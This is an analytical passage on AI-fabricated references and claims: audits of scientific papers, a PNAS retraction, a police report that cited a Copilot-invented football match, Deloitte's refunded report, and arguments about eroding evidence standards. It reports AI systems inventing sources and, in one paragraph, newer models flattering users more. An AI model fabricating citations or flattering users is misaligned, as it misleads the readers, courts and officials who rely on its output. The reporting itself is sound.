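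The most likely reason is that Topaz's team left out the 28 million references with no identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference usually entered the audit only if a person or software had attached another paper's identifier to it. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) made the same point and suggested that publishers' software often attaches these identifiers by mistake. For both studies to be right about PubMed Central, a little over 1% of the references without identifiers would have to be false, which seems quite possible.

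The standard of proof also differs, because Topaz's team had to establish each fabrication separately, while Zhao and colleagues count any rise in unmatched titles. If authors began citing more obscure sources after 2022, or catalogues became slower to list new sources, some of that rise would be unrelated to AI. Their total might also include real papers whose titles a chatbot garbled.

Topaz's figure is best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' as a rough estimate of the true number. Naddaf and Quill report a *Nature* analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references, which is much closer to Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

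### Two studies checked by hand

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from six language technology conferences held in 2024 and 2025 by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its branches. They looked up references to other papers in the field or on arXiv, flagged 2,950 papers in which at least one cited title had no match, and checked each flagged paper manually. They confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the latest of the six conferences, 3.7% of papers had at least one.

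Nine in ten of the flagged papers had no confirmed hallucination. The software had usually misread a title or failed to match it, which is why Zhao and colleagues needed to subtract a normal level of error. The result also suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem. Many of the lawyers who filed invented cases hadn't known that chatbots make things up, but people who publish at these conferences study language models professionally.

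Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, also looked for hallucinated references in computing education research. They selected 464 suspicious references from 113,588 in papers published since 2021 and searched for each by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained demonstrably false details, and they confirmed 30 in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

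Of the 30 references, 13 were entirely invented. The other 17 gave the title of a real paper with at least some false authors. One credited "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" to three well-known researchers who had not written it. A title search would match all 17, so Zhao and colleagues' method misses this kind of error.

### Paper mills and ordinary mistakes

Topaz told Retraction Watch that fabricated references were concentrated among large open-access publishers, where paper mills (businesses that sell finished papers to people who need publications) are also thought to be most active. One publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. The audit covered only open-access papers, so it can't show whether subscription journals have lower rates.

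Paper mills may account for part of the rise in fabricated references in medicine. That would explain who writes the papers but not how the references go wrong, because a mill can use a chatbot like anyone else. Mills are a less likely explanation for the cases at ACL conferences, and the thin spread of cases across journals of nearly every rank suggests that many ordinary authors are involved too.

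False references also existed before chatbots. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) traced a reference to a non-existent work through papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. He partly blames Google Scholar, which creates records for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Someone who searches for the title then finds the record and may copy it. Tay also cites a survey of 97 researchers, 41.5% of whom copied ready-made reference entries without checking them.

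Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from an ACL conference in 2024. The paper doesn't exist, but other papers cite it. An author can therefore find a reference invented by a chatbot on Google Scholar and cite it without having used a chatbot.

Many other suspicious references turn out to be harmless. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the records of the publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The largest group, 229, were correct in the paper and wrong only in the ACM's data. Another 225 had faulty author lists, mostly because names were missing.

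But researchers made careless mistakes of this kind before 2022 too, and Zhao and colleagues subtract the usual rate of such mistakes. Ordinary mistakes could explain the rise only if they had become much more common after 2022 for some reason other than language models. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, and arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44). The same pattern holds for individual papers. Language models therefore probably caused most of the increase, although neither large study can show where any particular reference came from.

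### From a list of numbers to a retraction

*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a case at the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that shows how a false reference can replace a real one. Two Israeli researchers were writing a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain. They had the PubMed numbers of the papers they wanted to cite and asked Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references.

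Each PubMed number identifies one paper in a public database, so converting it to a reference only requires looking it up. The numbers are arbitrary, so a language model that doesn't look them up can only guess. Copilot produced references in the right format, but mostly to papers that nobody can find.

The authors submitted the commentary without checking the reference list, and PNAS published it on 29 September 2025. The journal later noticed references it couldn't verify, and the authors explained how they had produced them. They had also generated the first figure with AI, which the journal's rules forbid. PNAS retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026.

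Other papers have also contained fabricated references. In December 2025, a journal retracted a paper on forty years of falling fertility in Hong Kong about two months after publishing it. Its senior author had requested the retraction, and he also stepped down as an associate dean. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on biased algorithms by an American high school student who had used AI to find and understand sources. The journal also found signs that someone had manipulated the peer review, but declined to give details. Retraction Watch reports that a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery were invented.

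### What does a false reference do to a finding?

A fabricated reference sometimes has no effect on a paper's conclusions. Many references support an introductory remark that every specialist already accepts, and the results of a clinical trial depend on its own data. If the PubMed numbers in the PNAS case were correct, the claims were based on real papers and may all have been true, but readers lost the means of checking them.

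In a review article, the cited papers are often the evidence. Suppose a review states that a drug halves the risk of relapse and cites a trial that doesn't exist. A guideline repeats the claim and cites the review, and a hospital leaflet repeats it and cites the guideline. Because the guideline and the review are both real, only a reader who checks the review's own sources discovers that there was never a trial.

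Topaz's team found 57% more fabricated references in review articles than in other papers. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were false. The University of Eastern Finland says other articles, including systematic reviews that inform medical care, have already cited some of those invented sources.

The most careful reviews have some protection against fabricated references, because systematic reviewers normally extract figures from each study they include, which is impossible if the study doesn't exist. This check doesn't cover claims in the introduction and discussion. The audit counted references but didn't measure their effects on patients, so its warning of danger to patients is a reasonable inference.

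A fabricated reference also gives reason to doubt the rest of the paper, because whoever cited the source can't have read it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that invented references are the "tip of the iceberg". He sees a bigger problem in AI-supplied references that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. Searching for the title won't expose these flaws, just as it won't expose real cases that are misdescribed in court.

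### How publishers responded in 2026

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They wrote that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that retractions might make others check more carefully. Topaz would retract a paper only if the false references were central to its conclusions, and would correct it if they were incidental. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, also thinks whether to retract depends on what the reference supports.

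Topaz's position seems better for the scientific record. Retracting a sound trial over one invented reference in its introduction would remove good evidence, and a correction can fix the reference list. But a correction is adequate only if someone also checks the other references.

Conferences and archives have tended to be stricter. In January, Sakai and colleagues argued against immediate penalties, partly because authors may have copied the error from a database. Later that year, according to Badalova and Mayr, final checks for the ACL's 2026 conference found that more than 100 accepted papers cited non-existent works. The organizers issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review. Denny and colleagues report that some computing education venues now do the same, that the ACM's policy allows it to retract papers over AI-related errors, and that one journal won't let authors caught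 with fabricated references resubmit their work. arXiv has moved to ban such authors, for one year according to Maiberg.

Large journal publishers have mostly turned to screening. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers with doubtful references to their authors, and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion. PLOS was still exploring options. It doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, since misconduct requires intent, and it leaves that judgement to the author's institution. 李 and 梅 report that the *Science* journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* already use software to verify references, and that *Science* had found no false ones in its published papers. Such software still flags many genuine references, so a person has to review the results.

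### Are newer models solving the problem?

In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The same month, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* described a Stanford study that found the newest models hardly ever invent references but flatter users more than before. Both reports fit the fall in wrong answers on factual tests and Charlotin's view that better tools explain most of the recent drop in court cases.

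The apparent improvement in newer models doesn't conflict with the rising numbers in the audits. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and Topaz's in February 2026, and a paper can take a year or more to go from first draft to print. Many people also use older or cheaper models. If the improvement is real, it should start to show in papers published in 2027.

The false references already in print will remain unless journals correct them, and they can mislead even AI systems that search for sources before citing them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent publications that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. An AI system that searches could find one of these records, copy it accurately, and add another false reference.

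## What happens when governments, police and consultancies rely on such text?

Officials, police officers and the consultants they hire usually write for someone who has to make a decision soon, whereas a false reference in a scientific paper may go unused for years before anyone acts on it. In each of the cases below, an institution put its name to claims or sources that did not exist.

### A football match that never took place

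In November 2025 the English club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli team, in Birmingham. A safety advisory group convened by the city council had to advise whether visiting fans could attend, and it relied mainly on West Midlands Police. Two official accounts describe what happened. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) is a report by British MPs, and *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) is a letter from the chief inspector of police.

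The police first briefed the group on 7 October, and Cooke found that briefing broadly accurate. Two days later the group's chair asked for a clearer reason to keep the fans out. The officer in overall command replied on 10 October with a letter that exaggerated Maccabi fans' part in disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier. According to the MPs, some of the letter's material came from an AI search. On 16 October the group advised that no Maccabi fans should attend.

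The Prime Minister called this the wrong decision, and the group agreed to reconsider it on 24 October, this time with a written police report. The report gave Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as a fixture against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. An interviewee at the force told Cooke's inspectors that the fictitious fixture came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the report. For example, the police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into the river, but the Dutch police said that the one person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter.

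The errors came out because someone leaked the report. *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police, who did not recognise parts of the account. On 1 December, when MPs asked about the West Ham match, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that his force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them, because nobody had told him about Copilot, but they criticised him for not finding out.

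The Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reports that Guildford stepped down that month. His acting successor switched Copilot off until the force had a policy for using it, according to Briefly's *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence*. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, announced it was investigating Guildford and four others. One is a staff member alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether any of them had a case to answer.

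### A consultancy's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024 Australia's employment department gave Deloitte a A$440,000 contract to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says the firm's report, published on 4 July 2025, found widespread problems with the system.

BusinessNow.mt reports that Chris Rudge, an academic, checked the citations and found that some of the works did not exist. Emails released by the employment department, DEWR, show that a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns. One citation was to a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, and it gave a publisher, year and page numbers.

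The department put a corrected version on its website on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The first version had also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. On the report's web page, DEWR (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections". DigiconAsia (2025), in *Big 4 firm faces massive diligence failure in contract for Australian government*, identifies the model as GPT-4o and reports that Deloitte had not disclosed its use.

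Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department in a letter of 14 October. It refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the fee, according to a Greens party press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*.

Both the firm and the department said that the findings and recommendations still stood. Both had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the reviewers had examined the system's rules and software directly, and an invented journal article doesn't change what the software does. An invented court quotation could matter more if any conclusion about the lawfulness of a penalty depended on it.

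### A health report from the White House

In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission released a report on the health of American children. The commission's 14 members included Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Agriculture Secretary and the heads of two federal agencies, according to AllSides' *Trump administration 'MAHA' health report cited nonexistent studies* (2025). Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies* describes how reporters at the news outlet NOTUS spent five days going through the report's 522 citations and found that seven of the cited papers did not exist.

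The White House press secretary called these "formatting issues" and declined to say whether anyone had used AI. PolitiFact notes that outside experts suspected AI use, but the origin of the seven references is still uncertain, so this case may not involve AI.

The correction is more revealing than the original mistake, because if officials can replace a claim's source within hours, the claim probably didn't come from that source. Kennard and Manto (2025), in *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, report that a new version appeared the same day. It replaced five of the invented references with completely different ones and two with real studies by the same authors. Dyer (2025), in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, found that the corrections introduced new errors.

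The report also misdescribed some real studies. Mariana Figueiro told NOTUS that it described her research on screens and sleep in college students as a study of children and named the wrong journal. Fortune (2025) also quotes a researcher who pointed out that her review, which compared antidepressants with each other and with placebo, did not cover psychotherapy.

### South Africa's policy on AI

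South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, after the Cabinet approved it for public comment. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account of what went wrong. An organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems in the draft. The next day the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April.

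Two officials, whom the department suspended, later acknowledged that they or their colleagues had used ChatGPT while editing the draft and had not disclosed it. The department's director-general also pointed to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but she did not confirm that the false references came from it.

Malatsi then appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the policy and its sources. The department planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, but Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that it has been delayed by at least two months.

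Within days of the withdrawal, another South African department had the same problem. According to allAfrica, News24 checked the references attached to a white paper on immigration, which the Cabinet had also approved, and found that 102 of the 148 were fake. Moyo (2026) reports in *Home Affairs officials suspended over AI ‘hallucinations’* that the Department of Home Affairs suspended a chief director and a director.

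### What an official name adds

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen at least knows where it came from, but the safety advisory group in Birmingham had no such warning. The police report it received included a sentence from Copilot alongside genuine intelligence, with nothing to tell them apart. Cooke found that some of the material had never passed through the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report. But the group had good reason to assume the police had checked what they sent, and the MPs accept that its members would not have wished to second-guess a partner organisation.

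The police then repeated the claims to other audiences, each time through a more authoritative speaker but without more evidence. One officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its main messages to the media on the report. According to the Home Affairs Committee, senior officers also quoted inaccurate material from Copilot in evidence to Parliament.

Approval adds authority in a similar way. South Africa's draft AI policy passed through drafting, internal review and the Cabinet. In *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026), Malatsi says his side gave "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. But *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its headline from his own admission. Both statements can be true, because ministers and senior officials read a draft for its policies, and each of them can reasonably suppose that someone more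 junior has checked the sources.

Several signatures on a document are weaker evidence than they look. If three people review it and each independently catches half of the false references, only one in eight gets through. If each assumes that another has checked them, all the false references get through, and the document still carries three signatures.

*Incident 1548* in the AI Incident Database reports that the department withdrew the reference list from its immigration white paper but kept the policy, saying that nothing in the body of the paper cited the references. That defends the policy, but it also means that the 148 listed sources supported no particular sentence and only gave readers the impression that research lay behind the paper.

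### Why some errors come to light

Outsiders exposed the errors in all of these documents. The dates below run from the day each document reached its readers to the first major press report of errors in it.

| Document | Reached its readers | Press reported errors | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | 22 May 2025 | 29 May 2025 | 7 |
| South African draft AI policy | 10 April 2026 | 25 April 2026 | 15 |
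| West Midlands Police report | 24 October 2025 | 23 November 2025 | 30 |
| Deloitte report | 4 July 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 49 |

The errors found fastest were in two prominent public documents that journalists had a motive to examine. Deloitte's report was public too, but it was about how welfare penalties were administered, and few readers knew the legal literature well enough to find a book title strange. The police report was not meant for the public, and without the leak its errors might never have come out. Thirty days was also too long, because the match took place on 6 November.

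The advisory group saw the police evidence before the match but had less reason than a journalist to look for mistakes in it. Its chair did ask for more justification, wanting information "robust and capable of carrying the weight" the group would place on it. The police responded with more claims, some of them from AI, much as the lawyers in *Mata* had responded with invented copies. The MPs thought the group should have examined these claims critically, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

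A claim with a precise source is much easier to test than one without. Anyone can look up whether West Ham played Maccabi on a given date, or search for the title of a book. The police also told the advisory group that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but gave no source for the figure. Guildford later called it a "professional assumption". Testing it meant asking the Dutch police, who said they had deployed 1,200. They also said they had mentioned 5,000 officers to their British colleagues, but about a different match, in Paris. Nobody can now settle who misunderstood whom, because the meeting wasn't recorded and the British officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

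Failing to check the 67 references in the South African policy delayed it by about eleven months. Checking them would have taken less than a day at the pace of the NOTUS reporters, who got through about 104 citations a day.

It also matters whether somebody has to answer for the text and knows how it was written. Guildford had to answer to Parliament for the police report, but he gave two wrong explanations because the staff who knew about Copilot hadn't told him. Deloitte's client could ask for its money back. In South Africa, two officials in each department were suspended, and members of Parliament asked whether blame for the AI policy could be limited to two people when so many had handled it. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

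### Did the inventions change any decisions?

The West Ham match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in a report written eight days later. The IOPC says that report "underpinned" the decision, which makes sense only if the decision includes the group's reconsideration of the ban on 24 October.

The letter of 10 October is more likely to have made a difference. The chair had asked for reasons, the letter supplied them, and the group decided on 16 October. Cooke notes that the officers who briefed the group that day did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, although he thinks the commanders had them in mind when they recommended the ban. The police also had genuine grounds for concern. They had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to arm themselves before the match, and the Dutch police confirmed that they had said they would never want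 Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again.

Cooke and the MPs both blame confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. In their view, the AI material strengthened a case that officers were already inclined to make, and they didn't check it because it matched what they expected. This is the most serious of the cases because fans lost the chance to attend a match partly due to a false account of how they had behaved, though the group might have banned them anyway.

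The others did less direct harm. The South African AI policy was only a draft, so its false references had not yet supported any rule. Deloitte's invented sources cost the firm money and embarrassed its client. The harm from the MAHA report is unclear. NPR's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025) says that officials were to base policy recommendations on the report and that the White House had asked Congress for another $500 million for the initiative. Any effects of the seven invented papers on those plans would be hard to separate from those of Kennedy's existing views. The real studies that the report misdescribed may have misled readers more than the invented ones, as with misdescribed cases in court.

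### How common is this?

News reports can't establish what happens when governments, police and consultancies rely on such text, because journalists tend to check important or controversial documents. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI errors that embarrassed governments, but nobody knows how many official documents journalists would have to read to find five more. The second South African case came to light soon after the first, which suggests that News24 had learned what to look for. Other departments may have reference lists with similar errors that no one has checked.

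News coverage also gives a skewed view of these errors. If a civil servant deletes a false reference before publication, it doesn't become news, so unsurprisingly outsiders found all the errors that did. Outsiders usually can't see internal briefings, such as the police report, although officials may act on them faster than on anything they publish.

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs has commissioned an independent review of every policy document it has produced since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. This is closer to the audits of scientific papers. If the reviewers publish how many documents they examined and how many contained false material, the review would give a rate for one department, though it may not be typical because it had a known problem.

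### The case for using AI anyway

None of the officials who dealt with the aftermath in Britain or South Africa concluded that public bodies should give up AI. The acting chief constable in Birmingham said his force would use Copilot in future. South Africa's director-general told Parliament that the answer was clearer rules on disclosure and checking. Public bodies have far more to read than their staff have time for, and a tool that can summarise a long report or find a relevant policy from another country lets them consider evidence they would otherwise miss.

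Staff also make mistakes without AI, and the police report contains many. Cooke attributes only one of the eight inaccuracies he lists to Copilot, although the MPs later saw evidence that AI had produced more of the claims about Amsterdam. People, rather than AI, apparently supplied the figure of 5,000 officers, decided to throw away the notes, and failed to consult Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban. Without AI, the report would probably still have been wrong and one-sided.

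A fair test would compare documents that similar teams wrote with and without AI under the same deadlines, counting errors and total hours, including time spent checking. These cases can't replace such a test because each inquiry began with a document that had already failed. But they suggest that the time saved in drafting is easy to overestimate when nobody has set aside time to check.

The bodies with the most to gain from AI may also be the least able to judge its output. When members of Parliament asked whether the South African department lacked the expertise to lead on AI policy, Malatsi agreed that it did. AI can make another country's policy paper, such as the Chilean one, readable for such a department in minutes. The department would need experts to judge whether the paper's proposals would suit South Africa, but staff without that expertise could search for the titles in its reference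 list.

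## Could shared standards of evidence decline?

Epistemic standards are the rules a group shares for deciding what counts as enough evidence for a claim. In the cases so far, people broke these rules, but the rules remained in force. Courts fined lawyers, journals retracted papers and South African departments suspended officials, because nearly everyone agreed that a cited source has to exist. Some writers fear that the rules themselves will weaken as fluent text becomes easier to produce. A court might stop expecting lawyers to have read the cases they cite, or a ministry might accept a report whose sources nobody has opened.

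The argument has five premises:

1. Many people accept fluent text without checking what supports it.
2. The habit spreads as people use AI for more of their work.
3. Institutions adjust their norms to the habit and ask for less evidence.
4. Later work, including later AI models, builds on the unsupported claims.
5. Correction can't keep up with the new errors.

A lasting decline in shared standards of evidence requires more than people accepting poorly grounded AI text. If others soon correct the errors, no one's standards change.

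### Is unchecked acceptance spreading?

The experiments on reliance support the claim that many people accept unsupported text. But payment and feedback led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers, so whether people accept such text depends partly on incentives, which employers, courts and journals can change.

AI use has spread. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from shifts in word frequency that language models had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024, and up to 9% in mathematics papers and the *Nature* journals. But this estimate doesn't distinguish researchers who have a chatbot tidy a paragraph and then check every sentence from those who paste in an answer unread.

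Invented references are better evidence that authors aren't checking their sources, because nobody who had tried to open the source would have cited it. Audits found that these references increased quickly up to early 2026. If they now become rarer, that wouldn't necessarily mean authors have started checking, since models may be inventing fewer of them.

### Do institutions lower their norms?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the norms and values that people in a field share, which particular hospitals, courts and newspapers put into practice. For example, journalists share a commitment to the truth, and a newspaper acts on it by checking facts and printing corrections.

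They argue that AI erodes these norms in three ways. People who hand skilled work over to AI lose the skill and spend their time fixing its mistakes. Automated decisions skip the reflection and conflict in which somebody might have objected. People also deal less with one another, so they lose the everyday contact through which they come to share a purpose.

The point about decisions fits some of the cases well. The judge in *Payne* signed an order that the prosecutor had drafted with AI, and so skipped much of the reasoning that writing it would have required. But judges adopted lawyers' drafts long before AI, and a higher court threw this order out. Hartzog and Silbey argue from how AI systems work that ordinary use will degrade institutions whatever anyone intends. Good evidence for a claim that strong would be that institutions that use AI heavily get worse faster than similar ones that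 don't. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, noted in its discussion of the essay and a reply by Andrew Perlman that public trust in institutions has fallen in the polls year after year. A further fall would therefore be hard to attribute to AI.

Written rules have mostly become stricter. Some conferences, archives and courts tightened theirs after the scandals, though mainly to prevent the errors that had caused the embarrassment, such as citing sources that don't exist.

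Standards of evidence can also loosen in everyday practice while the written rules stay the same. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes an Iowa school district that had to comply with a 2023 ban on library books depicting "sex acts". The district asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue because reviewing every book by hand would have taken too long. ChatGPT's answers took the place of reading the books, although nobody had decided that they were good enough evidence of what the books contained. Changes like this leave little record, so nobody knows how common they are.

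### Does later work build on the errors?

Wachter and colleagues distinguish the immediate harm of being misinformed from a slower harm to everyone. One careless answer about history does little damage, but the damage accumulates as people repeat such answers, publish them and train new models on them. This slower harm is hard to see until much of it has happened.

Wachter and colleagues use Scots Wikipedia as an example of how this works. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote most of its entries by looking up individual words in a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure. The entries made Scots look like English in a mock Scottish accent, but few people read them, so few noticed. AI companies train models on Wikipedia, and when Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it produced the same kind of mock Scots. They don't show that it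 learned this from Wikipedia, and it could have learned it from the many other examples online. The teenager also made these mistakes without a chatbot, but Wachter and colleagues worry that a chatbot would make the next enthusiast's mistakes much harder for non-experts to spot.

Software gives a more direct example. Language models asked for code sometimes recommend installing a package (a bundle of ready-made code) that doesn't exist, and they tend to invent the same name repeatedly. An attacker can therefore publish a real package under that name, containing both working and malicious code. Programmers who then check whether the package exists will find it, so that check will no longer reveal the model's mistake.

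"Model collapse" means that models get worse when developers train them on text or images from earlier models. Wachter and colleagues use it as a guide to what may happen to science and education. In their view, a little machine-made material does no harm, but the effect builds up as it spreads. Model collapse is a less reliable guide than it seems, because Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight different definitions in the research, some of them conflicting. They also concluded that several of the best-known disaster scenarios are easy to avoid and assume unrealistic conditions.

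A chatbot that searches the web can retrieve its own earlier answers, even if it is never retrained. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them without AI help. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, because a person wrote every word. But the list came from the model, and a chatbot that later searches for the best films may find the article and treat it as a separate source. *RAG Collapse* acknowledges that the same thing happens when writers all rely on Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

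### Can correction keep up?

The number of uncorrected errors in a field can level off even if people correct only some of them each year. Suppose that each year 1,000 new errors enter a field and people correct 10% of the uncorrected errors. The number of uncorrected errors rises until 10% of it equals 1,000, so it levels off at 10,000. In general, it levels off at *N*/*c*, where *N* is the number of new errors a year and *c* is the share corrected each year.

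Copying makes things worse. If each standing error also produces *b* copies a year, the total levels off at

*N* / (*c* − *b*)

as long as *c* is larger than *b*. With *b* at 5%, the 10,000 errors become 20,000. If *b* is larger than *c*, the total grows without limit, however small *N* is. So it matters less whether errors are common than whether people copy them faster than others correct them.

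For scientific papers, *c* seems to be very low, since publishers had acted on almost none of the papers in which Topaz's team found fabricated references. Google Scholar lists some non-existent papers because other papers cite them, so *b* isn't zero, but nobody has measured it. Courts correct errors much faster when an opponent has a reason to look for them. Better models reduce *N*, which helps in every case, but a field where copying outpaces correction would still get worse.

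### From one person's habits to everyone's

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, makes a philosophical version of the argument by distinguishing two ways a belief can be justified. A pharmacist may know why two drugs are dangerous together, while a customer may believe they are because the pharmacist is reliable. Most beliefs are justified in the customer's way, and a complex society couldn't work otherwise. But someone in the chain must be able to give the reasons. Hila calls this ability reflective knowledge, and argues that language models only pass on what people have already worked out.

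A "local threat" arises when one person stops trying to understand a subject because a chatbot's answers are reliable enough. This is close to what Quattrociocchi and colleagues call Epistemia. If enough people do the same, society holds fewer beliefs that anyone can justify, and the threat becomes "global". The new norm then discourages individuals from reasoning for themselves. If every other student gets a good mark for a chatbot's essay, the student who spends a week working out an argument gets little reward for it. Future models also have fewer well-reasoned texts to learn from.

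Hila argues that as models get better at a task, people have less reason to think it through themselves. This makes the argument harder to dismiss by pointing to falling error rates. But Hila accepts that if reliable knowledge stagnated, people would again benefit from reasoning for themselves, which might stop the decline. The argument is conceptual and includes no data on how strong either effect is.

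The claim that models only pass on human reasoning also looks too strong now. When an AI system writes a proof that Lean accepts, the reasoning is written out for anyone to follow, even if no human thought of it first, though Hila could reply that somebody still has to follow it.

### Uniform answers

In another version of the argument, the main danger is that everyone gets the same answer, even if that answer isn't false. Wachter and colleagues expect language models to favour majority accounts of history and science, because those appear most often in the training text. Safety training can add to this, since a model that avoids sensitive subjects may decline to discuss violence against a minority and so leave it out of the history its users learn.

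Gur-Arieh and colleagues look at words that people can reasonably understand in several ways, such as "hate speech" or a "qualified" applicant. A chatbot usually applies one meaning with no sign that there are others. People do this too, but one person's reading competes with other people's, and when a court decides what a word means, it gives reasons and the losing side can appeal. If several models apply the same meaning, or developers use one model's judgements as the correct answers when testing others, the alternatives may disappear without anyone having argued against them.

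Uniformity also makes errors harder to catch. If two doctors each misjudge 10% of cases independently, both are wrong about 1% of the time, so a second opinion is valuable. If both repeat the same model's advice, and it is wrong in 10% of cases, they are both wrong 10% of the time and never disagree, so the second opinion gives the patient no extra information.

Theoretical work suggests something similar. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a single global system replacing specialised local systems that pool what people know. In the model, this change worsens learning on at least one subject. Some researchers call a steady narrowing of ideas "knowledge collapse", and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that a variety of models reduces it.

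The best evidence about real behaviour is more encouraging. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the references in researchers' papers before and after they started writing with AI. Afterwards they were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. Results were similar after Bing added a chatbot in February 2023. People who reached arXiv through Bing then opened books 26.3% more often, relative to people who came through Google.

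Zhao and colleagues found that papers with untraceable references leaned towards famous researchers. Both findings can be right, because people who cite papers that don't exist are probably a careless minority of those who write with AI. But a wider range of sources doesn't guarantee a wider range of conclusions, and neither study measured conclusions.

Uniform output is sometimes desirable, as when every chatbot gives the same safe limit for paracetamol. Uniformity does harm where people reasonably disagree or where the shared answer is wrong. The claim that uniform output matters more than false output therefore seems overstated, since much of the harm comes from output that is both uniform and false.

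### A model in which accurate AI destroys knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use "collapse" in a different sense, for a community whose stock of general knowledge shrinks to nothing. The AI in their model never misleads anyone. The model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms, and makes these assumptions:

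1. A good decision needs both kinds. Knowing the symptoms is useless to someone who knows nothing about disease.
2. People learn through effort. It teaches them about their own case, and as a by-product adds a little to what everyone knows. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug, for example, can post the solution online.
3. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit that person noticeably, so people decide how much effort to make by thinking only of their own case.
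4. AI gives advice about the particular case. The more accurate it is, the less effort people make.
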